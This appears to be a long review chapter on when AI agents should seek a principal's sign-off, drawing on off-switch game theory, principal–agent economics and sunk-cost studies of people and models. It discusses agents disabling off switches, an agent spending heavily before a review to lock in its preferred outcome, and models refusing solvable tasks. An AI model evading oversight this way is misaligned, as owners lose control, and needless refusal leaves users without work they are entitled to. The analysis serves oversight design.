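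### When to ask for sign-off

An agent can also learn by asking its principal, who may know of a buyer for the brand or notice that the agent has misread a contract. But an answer takes time, and the principal may be wrong.

Let m be the probability that a proposed step is a mistake, d the probability that the reviewer catches a mistake, and L the part of the loss from a mistake that nobody can recover. Without a review, the average unrecoverable loss is m·L. The review prevents a share d of the mistakes, so it reduces that loss by m·d·L.

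The reviewer's time costs R, and the delay costs W. The reviewer may also veto a step that was right. If v is the probability of vetoing a sound step and G is what that step would have gained, wrong vetoes cost (1 − m)·v·G on average. The agent should ask when

m·d·L > R + W + (1 − m)·v·G

Suppose an agent wants to sell a shop's assets and dismiss its staff. There is a 10 percent chance that this is a mistake, which would permanently destroy $40,000, and a reviewer catches half of all mistakes. Asking the reviewer first saves an average of 10% × 50% × $40,000, or $2,000. If the answer takes three days and the shop costs $1,000 a week to keep open, the delay costs about $430. If a sound closure gains the owner $5,000 and the reviewer vetoes one in 20 of them, wrong vetoes cost an average of 90% × 5% × $5,000, or $225. Asking first is therefore worth about $1,350 on average, before subtracting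 the cost of the reviewer's time.

Now suppose the agent only wants to pause the shop, with $500 at stake. At the same probabilities, asking saves $25. Even if the pause had a 50% chance of being a mistake, asking would save only $125, much less than the cost of a three-day delay. The agent should pause the shop and tell the owner afterwards.

Asking before the sale is worth the cost of the delay if the chance of a mistake is above about 2 percent. If that chance is 10 percent, asking is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only 11 percent of mistakes, though whether real reviewers catch that many is an empirical question. If the owner could rebuild most of what a mistaken sale destroyed, and only $8,000 was lost for good, asking would save $400, slightly less than the delay costs.

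The agent can reduce the harm from delay by asking early. If it plans to close after 31 weeks without an order, it can ask in week 30 and have the answer in time. If an order came in the meantime, the request would be unnecessary.

The rule is weak because it relies on the agent's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. An overconfident agent that puts this chance at 1 percent instead of 10 percent calculates a saving of $200 and goes ahead without asking. The owner therefore has good reason to decide in advance which steps need sign-off, based on how much each step could destroy rather than how sure the agent is.

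### Why an agent would accept a veto

A sign-off rule is useless if the agent has a reason to get around it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would have such a reason. In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

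Let U be the value of the action to the human, where being switched off counts as zero. A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is positive. The robot's incentive to ask, compared with its next best choice, is therefore

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0]·Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·Pr(U < 0) }

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot believes the action could turn out either good or bad. Suppose selling the shop has a 90 percent chance of gaining the owner $5,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing the owner $40,000. Selling at once is worth $500 on average. Asking first is worth $4,500 on average because the owner would stop a bad sale, so Δ is $4,000. The sign-off inequality gives the same figure for a reviewer who costs nothing and never errs.

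The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence. A human veto is useful to the robot only because it is more likely when the action is bad. If the off switch were pressed at random, the robot would do at least as well by disabling it and choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allowed for a human who makes errors, mostly when little is at stake. The human permits the action with probability π = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β at $10,000, an owner would stop 98 percent of sales that lose $40,000, but would also veto 38 percent of sales that gain $5,000. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to ask becomes

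Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the action, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overrides were random. A robot that is nearly certain and faces an unreliable human should therefore not ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

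In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to ask but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too certain has little reason to defer to an irrational human and one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

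Several of the game's assumptions fail in an ordinary business. Asking is free in the game, but an owner's answer can take days. If the chance of a bad sale were 1 percent instead of 10, Δ would be $400, and a delay that cost $430 would be enough to make the agent act alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also considers how the cost of sending a message changes the best strategy. The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the argument can reverse if the agent treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention as mere interference.

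The assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows is the least realistic for an agent that runs a shop every day. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files with an assistant's help. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

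| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best reply is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even when the human is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same goal, the assistant should sometimes act without asking.

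Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or letting the human and the assistant exchange limited messages, can make the best assistant ask less often. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. An agent that asks to close a shop should therefore send the order history, the correspondence and the accounts along with its recommendation. An owner who sees only the recommendation may be no better able to judge it than the person who doesn't know which code is about to run.

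### Formal and real authority

Economists have long studied a similar problem inside companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A manager who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it, because choosing an alternative blindly could be worse. The subordinate who wrote the proposal then has real authority without formal authority.

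In their model, the principal learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. The principal's preferred option is worth B to the principal, while the agent's preferred option is worth a fraction α of that on average. If the principal keeps the right to decide, the expected value, before the cost of studying the options, is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Suppose an owner properly studies one proposal in five (E = 0.2), the agent is informed 90 percent of the time (e = 0.9), α is 0.8 and B is $10,000. The owner gets $7,760 on average, and the agent's proposal goes through unexamined in 72 percent of cases. If the owner instead let the agent decide, and advised only when the agent knew nothing, the average would be $7,400. Keeping formal authority is therefore worth $360, or E·e·(1 − α)·B, because the right to overrule matters only when both sides are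 informed and disagree. If the owner studied every proposal, that right would be worth $1,800.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority towards the subordinate. One is overload, since a principal who supervises many agents has less time for each. Another is urgency, since a principal with little time before an opportunity expires investigates briefly or not at all. If an agent first mentions closure when the shop has three days of cash left, the principal signs off with hardly any review. Aghion and Tirole observe that a subordinate whose aims differ from the principal's might delay a proposal to avoid scrutiny, although a principal who suspects this may look more closely.

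Supervision also has drawbacks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled makes less effort to find good options and may withhold information that would help the principal overrule them. They were describing employees who care about their own careers and comfort, and whether AI agents react to supervision this way is an open question.

An option between prior approval and full delegation is to let the agent act without permission and have the owner review the decision later, reversing it if that is worthwhile. This works well when the agent pauses a shop, but it amounts to full delegation when the agent deletes records that have no backup, because the owner cannot restore them. The owner's approval is therefore most valuable before steps that are hard to reverse, but only if the owner has the time and records to judge them.

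### Learning when to ask

An owner can't list every situation in which an agent should ask, so the agent needs some way to recognise them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) stresses that an agent allowed to ask also needs a method for deciding when to do so.

Ordinary learning algorithms try every action and improve with experience, which works only if the agent can recover from its errors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No algorithm can guarantee a good result if it has no information to tell the two apart.

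The proposed solution is a mentor who shows the agent what to do when asked. Before each step, the agent looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action it is considering. If it finds one that is close enough, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks, follows the mentor's choice and remembers it. The key assumption is that what was right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones.

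Plaut and colleagues prove that, under this and some standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor goes to zero over time, and so does the share of steps at which it asks. They compare separate runs of the mentor and the agent from the same starting point, so if the agent ruins a business in its first week, its shortfall includes everything the mentor would have gone on to earn.

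The guarantee is weak when situations are complicated. Over T steps, the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the bound for 10,000 steps is 1,000 questions when n is 1 and about 6,600 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues add that the agent must measure similarity perfectly, and that reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem. The agent also learns only to do about as well as its mentor, so it would learn poorly from one who approves everything without looking.

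An agent that runs a single shop may only once have to decide whether to close it. It would have no earlier closures to compare this one with, so under this method it should ask. A company whose agents run thousands of shops could collect enough decisions for its agents to handle routine closures alone, provided the mentor judged the early ones carefully.

Sometimes nobody is available to ask. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) gave an agent a choice between abstaining and committing to an action that may do unlimited damage. They proved that an agent that always commits on the first round, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, can face an infinite expected loss. But they also proved that an agent that meets only very unfamiliar situations has no safe way to learn which actions are good.

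In their model, abstaining is always safe and incurs no loss, but the agent doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Declining to close a shop, by contrast, costs $1,000 a week and may bring the order that shows the shop was worth keeping.

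## Sunk-cost experiments on people and models

An agent that follows the stopping rules above closes a hopeless shop as readily after losing $100,000 as after losing $1,000. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people do the same, and researchers have recently given language models versions of those tests.

### Funding a failing division again

The organisational psychologist Barry Staw published the standard test of escalation of commitment in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). He had 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products. The students read ten years of financial results. Half of them then chose which division would get $10 million for research and development, while the other half were told that an earlier executive had made that choice. All the students saw the next five years' results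 and split another $20 million between the divisions. Staw decided at random whether the funded division improved or declined.

Students who had picked a division that then declined gave it about $13 million of the new money, while students who saw the same decline after someone else had picked the division gave it a little over $9 million. Both groups saw the same figures, so better prospects can't explain the difference. Staw argued that people keep funding a failure to justify having chosen it.

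Later replications have produced less clear results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in an atlas of replication studies, lists a failed replication by Białek and colleagues from 2021 and a mixed one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. It is therefore uncertain how much personal responsibility adds to escalation.

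### Planes, ski trips and theatre tickets

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, looked at past spending more directly. They asked students to imagine being president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90 percent complete, a rival began selling a faster, cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the money. Another group read a version in which no work had begun and an employee suggested spending $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

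However, the two groups faced different choices. In the first story, $1 million finishes a $10 million plane. In the second, it buys a plane that costs $1 million in total and is probably worse. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and asked a third group about a new $10 million plane. Again, 10 of 60 agreed, but the remaining cost in that version was ten times higher. A fair comparison would offer the nearly finished plane to someone who had spent nothing on it, such as a company that received it as a gift. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some students continued because finishing was cheap, which is a sound reason.

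In a related experiment, students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41 out of 100 among those told their company had already spent the money, and 34 among those told it would be starting afresh. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the decision or followed from it. If the optimism comes first, telling a manager to ignore sunk costs won't help much, because the manager will sincerely report that the project still has good prospects.

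Another question avoids the problem of remaining costs. A traveller has bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then finds that both are on the same weekend. The traveller can't sell or return either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan. But Arkes and Blumer also asked about a traveller who had won a free choice between the two trips from a radio station, and 44 of 86 students still chose Michigan. They treated this second version as a test of whether it matters whose money is at stake. Its result also raises a doubt about the first, since a traveller who has paid nothing has no sunk cost. Some students may have assumed that a $100 trip is better than a $50 one, even though they were told that the traveller expected to enjoy Wisconsin more.

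In the theatre experiment, which used real money, the ticket seller at Ohio University's theatre randomly charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who had bought as couples. In the first half of the season, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, and the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half, so the effect lasted about six months. The evidence for it is modest, because each group had fewer than 20 people and the differences only just passed a one-sided statistical test.

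Arkes and Blumer suggest that people behave this way because they dislike appearing wasteful. In one question, a person has cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and has to throw one away. Most students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner. The same dislike that makes people stop too late can also keep them from spending when they should. In another question, the owner of a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. It was 50 percent faster than the owner's current press and cost half as much to run. When the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students would buy it, but only 43 of 81 would when that money had gone on the current press.

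Past spending affected the students even when it was not theirs. When the plane story described a company in the third person, 37 of 58 students said it should finish the plane, while 2 of 37 said it should start one. So an adviser with no stake in a project may still recommend continuing it. Teaching didn't help much. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to economics students who had met the concept of sunk cost in class that semester, and about a third chose Michigan, as did about a third of psychology students who had never studied economics.

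Findings are mixed on whether careful thinkers are less prone to sunk-cost behaviour. An encyclopedia entry, *sunk cost fallacy*, cites a 2021 study by Ronayne and colleagues in which people with a greater capacity for cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first intuition, showed less of it. Białek and colleagues reported in the same year that escalation was independent of cognitive reflection.

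### Inventors who carried on and founders who stopped

Questionnaires do not test whether people make the same error with their own money. Thomas Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance After Being Told to Quit*, surveyed independent inventors who had submitted an invention for expert assessment and been advised to stop. The advice predicted commercial failure well. About three in ten inventors kept spending money on the invention, and about half kept spending time on it. Those who were more optimistic or had already spent more were more likely to continue.

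The second finding fits a sunk-cost effect but doesn't prove one. The earlier spending wasn't randomly assigned, so the inventors who had spent most may have had the most faith in their idea from the start. Some may also have known something the assessors didn't. The study is better evidence of how often people carry on after an informed outsider has told them to stop.

Randomised trials with founders tested a way to improve such decisions. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues (2020), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, followed 116 Italian startups for about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. Half also learned to state why their idea should work, derive hypotheses from that and test them rigorously. These founders performed better and switched to a different idea more often, but they were no more likely to drop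 out in the early stages. In a larger replication by Camuffo and colleagues (2024), which covered 759 firms in four trials, founders taught this method ended their ventures more often.

The training changes how founders collect evidence about the future, which a lecture on sunk costs does not. A founder who has written down that 20 of 100 visitors should place an order finds it harder to treat three orders as encouraging. Such a threshold is close to a stopping rule, and an owner could require an agent to set one before it spends anything. But a higher rate of endings is not in itself an improvement, since some of the additional endings may have been false stops.

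### When past spending is a good reason

Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that considering past spending is rational in many situations, because it can carry information, affect reputations and leave less money and time for alternatives.

Past spending can be evidence that a project is good. Suppose a new agent takes over a project and knows only that its predecessor kept funding it after seeing early results. If the predecessor continued 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and half of all projects are good, the chance that this one is good rises to 73 percent. The new agent is right to give weight to the spending. But once it has read the early results itself, the spending adds little information. If the predecessor tended to escalate and also continued 80 percent of bad projects, the spending is no evidence of whether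 this project is good.

Time already spent can also be evidence for continuing or for stopping, depending on how successes arrive. Arkes and Blumer discuss an argument by Northcraft and Wolf that someone who has waited a long time for a bus has good reason to keep waiting. If buses come exactly every 20 minutes, a person who arrives at a random time waits ten minutes on average, but after 15 minutes the average remaining wait is only two and a half. In the earlier shop example, by contrast, each silent week makes success look less likely.

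Quitting can be expensive because suppliers may refuse to invest in a partnership with a company known for abandoning its projects. This is a future cost, so the agent can count it like any other. If quitting would cost $5,000 in lost trust, that is a reason to accept up to $5,000 in further losses, but not to try to recover the $100,000 already spent.

The argument from commitment is that people give up too easily. A founder who expects to lose heart in the fifth week of a sound 31-week trial might resolve to finish whatever they start. That resolution would protect the trial, but it would also keep the founder going in week 60. A stopping rule gives the same protection and includes a date for quitting.

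These defences show that past spending often goes together with something relevant, but not that the spending itself should count once the agent has considered everything else. An experiment can isolate the effect of the spending only if it holds the other relevant factors constant, which the plane story did not quite do.

Sunk costs can also affect who decides. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed, reasoning that nobody would stop a project with a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground. An agent that wanted to keep its shop open could use the same tactic by spending heavily just before a review. An owner prone to the sunk-cost effect would then be less willing to close the shop, even with full authority to do so. A spending limit until the review would prevent the agent from spending this way.

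### One model in four scenarios

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies.

The first study ran 2,000 trials and closely followed the original. In some trials, the model chose a division to fund, learned how it had performed and then divided the $20 million. In others, it took over after a predecessor had made the first choice. When the model had made that choice itself, the prompt also warned that its job depended on sound judgment. The table shows the average amount given to the division funded first, with Staw's results rounded.

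| First investment | Students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, which failed | about $13 million | $4.65 million |
| Own choice, which succeeded | about $9 million | $14.41 million |
| Someone else's choice, which failed | about $9 million | $5.18 million |
| Someone else's choice, which succeeded | about $8 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved money away from failure and towards success, and it gave slightly less to a failing division if it had chosen that division itself. In the 500 trials where it had chosen the failing division, it never gave that division more than $8 million. Barkett and colleagues call this rational divestment. The result is clear evidence against escalation in this setting, but it doesn't show good judgment, because the task has no correct answer. A model that always followed the latest trend would produce similar figures, and it would close a shop too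 early after a few bad weeks.

In the second study, the model advised a financial vice president who had made the first investment alone and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money to the other one. Only 500 of the 2,000 trials tested escalation, because only in those had the first investment failed and the vice president wanted to reinvest. The model supported none of those 500 plans. Barkett and colleagues report that the model "supported escalation" in 26 percent of all trials, but that figure averages its support for every plan, including those that moved money away.

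Even that zero is hard to interpret. After a failure, the model also supported only 12.6 percent of the plans to move the money to the other division. After a success, it supported 85.8 percent of the plans to leave the successful division and 5.6 percent of the plans to stay with it. This is nearly the reverse of how it invested its own budget. Either the model advised very differently from how it invested, or the coding of "support" did not measure agreement with the plan.

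### Groups of models

In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before a decision about a failing division. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 249 of 251 trials (99.2 percent) when the two were equals who decided together, and in 115 of 249 (46.2 percent) when one was a vice president who decided alone and the other only advised.

If these figures are right, even an adviser without a vote changes the result greatly, since the model acting alone never gave most of the money to the division it had chosen and seen fail. But Barkett and colleagues do not state what counted as escalation, and their figures conflict. They report that Consumer Products received an average share of 0.992 in the trials with equals and 0.462 in the others, identical to the escalation rates. Those shares imply an average of about 0.73 over all 500 trials, but they report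 0.487. They also put the number of escalations expected by chance at about 68 in each group, but their totals imply about 182, and 68 is roughly the expected number of trials without escalation.

The match may have arisen because the analysis counted money for Consumer Products as escalation regardless of which division had failed, or because the table contains an error. In the discussion, Barkett and colleagues describe the model's behaviour in the first three studies as rational, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.2 percent figure. Until someone recodes the trials with a stated rule, the result is a reason to test groups of agents but does not reliably estimate how they behave.

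Two equal agents could plausibly escalate their commitment where one would not, because each may take the other's agreement as independent support even though both are copies of one model reading the same figures. An owner who wants a second opinion on closing a shop would then get little from a second copy of the same agent. A useful experiment would compare pairs of equals with a single model that deliberates for the same number of rounds, to separate the effect of having a colleague from the effect of extra discussion.

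### Bias or acting

In the fourth study, the model played a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than two decades. That division was declining while its competitor gained momentum. The vice president's stock options depended on the declining division, and the prompt also described a divorce, a child's college fees, an insecure job and a reputation at risk. The model then divided $50 million between the declining division and its competitor. Over 2,000 trials, it gave the declining division 68.95 percent of the money on average, and at least 60 percent in 97.45 percent of trials.

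Barkett and colleagues read this as strong escalation. But the model had made no earlier choice in the conversation. It was told to weigh the decision as a character who faced sunk costs and cared about a legacy, and whose past and interests both favoured one division. Anyone playing that role well would have done much the same. The character also had a conflict of interest with the company that was unrelated to sunk costs, because supporting the division could protect the value of the character's stock options.

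The study has no control that would separate these explanations. One such control could keep the vice president's 20 years of loyalty but put the options in the rising division instead. If the model still favoured the old division, loyalty or past investment would be the better explanation. Another could keep the options and the family troubles but make the vice president new to the company. Barkett and colleagues instead compare the result with an even split, which is not obviously the right allocation when one division is doing better.

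The result matters to an owner even if the model is only playing a role. An agent told to act as the passionate founder of a shop may also show a founder's reluctance to close it. The owner can fix that by changing the instructions, whereas a bias learned in training would remain under any role.

### A study that found nothing

A year later, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model decided whether to continue a failing business project, and only some prompts included a sentence about money already invested. The prompts either named the bias under study or presented the task as routine work, and they used either the textbook scenario or an invented project. The model had no personality, an agreeable one or a sceptical one, which made 12 combinations with 160 responses each.

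In nine of the 12, the earlier investment did not change how often the model continued. In the other three, the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in the studies of people that Bose uses for comparison. Bose also cites work by Pagliaro (2026) that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

However, the prompts made the decision easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model could answer correctly by repeating this. An agent that runs a shop has to estimate the prospects itself. The study did not test whether past spending would distort that estimate, as the students' judgments of the radar plane's chances suggest it could.

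Another difficulty is that models may recognize the experiments. Language models have probably read many descriptions of sunk costs, nearly all of which include the advice to ignore them. Bose shows how much recognition can matter with a different experiment, in which several scripted participants give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never followed them when the task looked routine, but it did so in 83.3 percent of cases when the prompt named the conformity study, often after stating the correct answer. Textbook descriptions of that study show people giving in, whereas descriptions of sunk costs also include the right choice, so recognizing a sunk-cost experiment could push a model towards the correct answer.

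The invented projects and unlabelled prompts make it unlikely that the model was only reproducing a memorised passage. It may still have applied a general lesson about sunk costs learned from such passages. That lesson would help with decisions that resemble the examples in those passages, but an agent's real decisions rarely come with a separate sentence about unrecoverable money.

Two broader studies do little to settle the matter. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024. Its judgment score pools sunk cost with some 30 biases, so most of the reported average shift of 2.7 to 7.7 points could come from the other biases. The paper does cite an earlier study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though the expected value favoured stopping.

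They also found that telling a model to rely only on objective facts can make it less accurate. On questions about the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments and hold on to losing ones, this kind of instruction lowered accuracy from 82.4 to 62.8 percent. An owner should therefore test such an instruction before relying on it to keep an agent from stopping too late.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models released between 2022 and 2024 on 16 classic questions, none of them about sunk costs. The closest question was about losses. People usually prefer a sure $500 to an even chance of winning $1,000, but prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made this pair of choices every time, while Llama 3 70B never did.

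Arkes and Blumer had used this pattern to explain the sunk-cost effect. Someone who has already lost money is tempted by a gamble that might win it back, and stopping turns a possible loss into a certain one. By that account, three of the four models had the tendency that leads people to escalate. Some models nevertheless show no sunk-cost effect, which suggests that the account is incomplete or doesn't apply to models. Nobody has tested both effects on the same current model with matched stakes, so it isn't yet clear which.

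### Dead ends in a longer task

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) uses a more demanding test, which makes the earlier work part of the task instead of describing it. Xiao and Yu built small collections of documents about fictional people and events. One question asks which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. The correct trail leads from a delegation to its leader, then to the leader's biography and a founding record. Another trail starts with the organising committee and leads to a company unrelated to the answer.

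Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu added up to ten searches along the false trail to its record, as if it had already made them. The agent could then take 12 actions of its own. For comparison, other runs began with ten equally long searches through irrelevant documents, or with no history. Xiao and Yu counted the agent as having switched if at least one of its later searches returned mostly documents from a productive route.

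Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch after the false trail than after the irrelevant searches. The drop was 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and between 3.6 and 17.4 points for six others. MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop. Qwen3-Next had the largest drop. It switched in every run without a history, in 87 percent of runs after irrelevant searches, and in only 23.5 percent after the false trail. The length of the record therefore explains 13 points of its decline, and the false trail explains the other 63.5.

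Two details suggest that this apparent sunk-cost effect has a different cause. Xiao and Yu also presented identical notes as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in any model. Staw's students, in contrast, gave more to a failure when they had chosen it. Qwen3-Next also switched much less after only two false steps, when it had invested very little. The models may simply have continued the pattern in front of them.

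The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. After the prepared searches, the agent was told to continue "from where you left off", which an agent following a wrong lead could interpret as an instruction to keep following it. Repeating the test with a neutral request to answer the question would show how much of the effect comes from obeying that instruction.

None of the models had done the work described in its record. In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu left the record empty and steered the agent's first searches towards the dead end, so that the agent made the mistaken effort itself. Among agents that went on to search without steering, switching was generally common. But many runs ended before that point, possibly the runs in which the agent was most committed to the dead end, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

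*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also let models build up their own progress, using a game that psychologists had designed to study persistence. The player accepts offers of different animals, makes progress towards a goal and can abandon it when another becomes more valuable. The researchers used these choices to estimate how valuable the alternative had to be before a player was equally likely to leave or stay. Each model played 40 times. Qwen3 32B persisted too long, much as people do. However, the human data were public, so the model may have seen them in training.

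The studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Models mostly ignore a sunk cost when a short question explicitly includes both the cost and the project's prospects. Some persist with a failing approach when their context is full of past work and they have to notice the failure themselves. An agent running a shop is nearly always in the second situation, so a good score on textbook questions is weak evidence that it will close the shop in time.

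Passing the decision to another agent doesn't automatically help. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gave coding agents the flawed, unfinished work of an earlier agent and found that they tended to let it define what was left to do. For three models, the success rate was 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points lower in runs that kept more of the earlier work than usual than in runs that kept less.

AI agents allow a cleaner experiment than Staw could run. A researcher could have an agent manage a shop for several months and then ask it whether to close the shop. A fresh copy of the same model would get the same accounts, order history and market data, but not the record of the first agent's plans and decisions. The shop's prospects would be the same in both cases, so if the first agent chose to stay open more often across many pairs, its own history would be the likely cause. Owners could run the same check before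 a real decision. The second agent should estimate the shop's prospects before it sees the first agent's recommendation, since reading about an unfinished plan may bias it toward staying open too.

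## Stopping too early and too late in agent tasks

Staw's funding task has no correct answer, so it can't show whether a model moved its money at the right time. But many agent tasks have outcomes that researchers can check. Hidden tests show whether a software repair works, and an answer key shows whether a research agent found the right name. Researchers can then work out what stopping earlier would have saved or lost.

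### Submitting before the work is done

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave five language models three discovery games. In one, the agent crosses alien organisms that carry three copies of each gene and has to infer how they inherit their traits. In another, it feeds pairs of letter sequences into a machine that transforms them by five hidden rules. In the third, it has to work out the effects of lettered squares on a grid. The agent can submit its conclusions only once.

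Some models submitted very early and others very late, so Luo and colleagues ran the games both with a fixed number of experiments and with the agent choosing the number. In the letter game, the five models averaged between 54 and 99 tool calls when the number of experiments was fixed, and between 18 and 25 when they could choose. Qwen3-235B's score fell by 6.4 points. In the genetics game, DeepSeek-V3 went from 71 calls to 12 but scored slightly better.

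More time helps only an agent that can use it, so a short run is not always a false stop. Luo and colleagues also tested one model, GLM-4.5, with limits from 25 to 150 steps. Its score in the grid game peaked at 125 steps and then fell, and in the genetics game it did best with the shortest limit. The extra steps helped more when the researchers cleared the agent's history once it grew too long and had the agent reread its notes.

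Training may be one cause of early quitting. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), small models explored text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without being given a task. Some got stuck in loops and others ended their exploration early. Qwen3-4B's average coverage score dropped from 28.5 percent to 18.8 percent after training that rewarded the model for completing tasks.

An agent can also stop comparing its options too early and then stick with its choice for too long. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose 50 times between two helpers, one of which was better. A standard algorithm mostly used the better helper and occasionally tried the other. The language models settled on one helper within the first few rounds and stayed with it, which in many runs was the worse one.

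Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of such settling inside the model. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the runs' hidden states at the fourth step (the internal numbers from which the model computes its next word). On questions where the hidden states were more alike, the runs varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. Much of this correlation arose because the runs had retrieved similar documents.

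The measure detects whether an agent has settled, but not whether it settled too soon. Levels of similarity overlapped between questions the model usually got right and questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer. Telling the model to commit to one strategy made its runs more alike than adding neutral text of the same length did, but no more accurate.

### Carrying on when success is out of reach

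Newer models have been tested mostly for the opposite error. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 solvable tasks impossible by removing from each the tools that three strong models had all used to solve it. Nine models then had to judge, before starting, whether each task could be done. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5 percent of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9 percent. Human checkers found that about 6 percent of a sample of the tasks were still possible, too few to explain these rates.

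However, an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score on this measure. The two most cautious models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also completed the fewest of the original, solvable tasks, about 51 and 50 percent, compared with 56 to 60 percent for the others. Their caution may have kept them from completing some tasks they could have done.

Cheng and colleagues report that dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6 to 17.5 percent. The comparison may cover only DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since that model's average is also 54.6 percent, while the average for all nine models is about 49 percent. Still, the result suggests that an owner could have one agent check whether a plan is feasible before another starts spending money on it.

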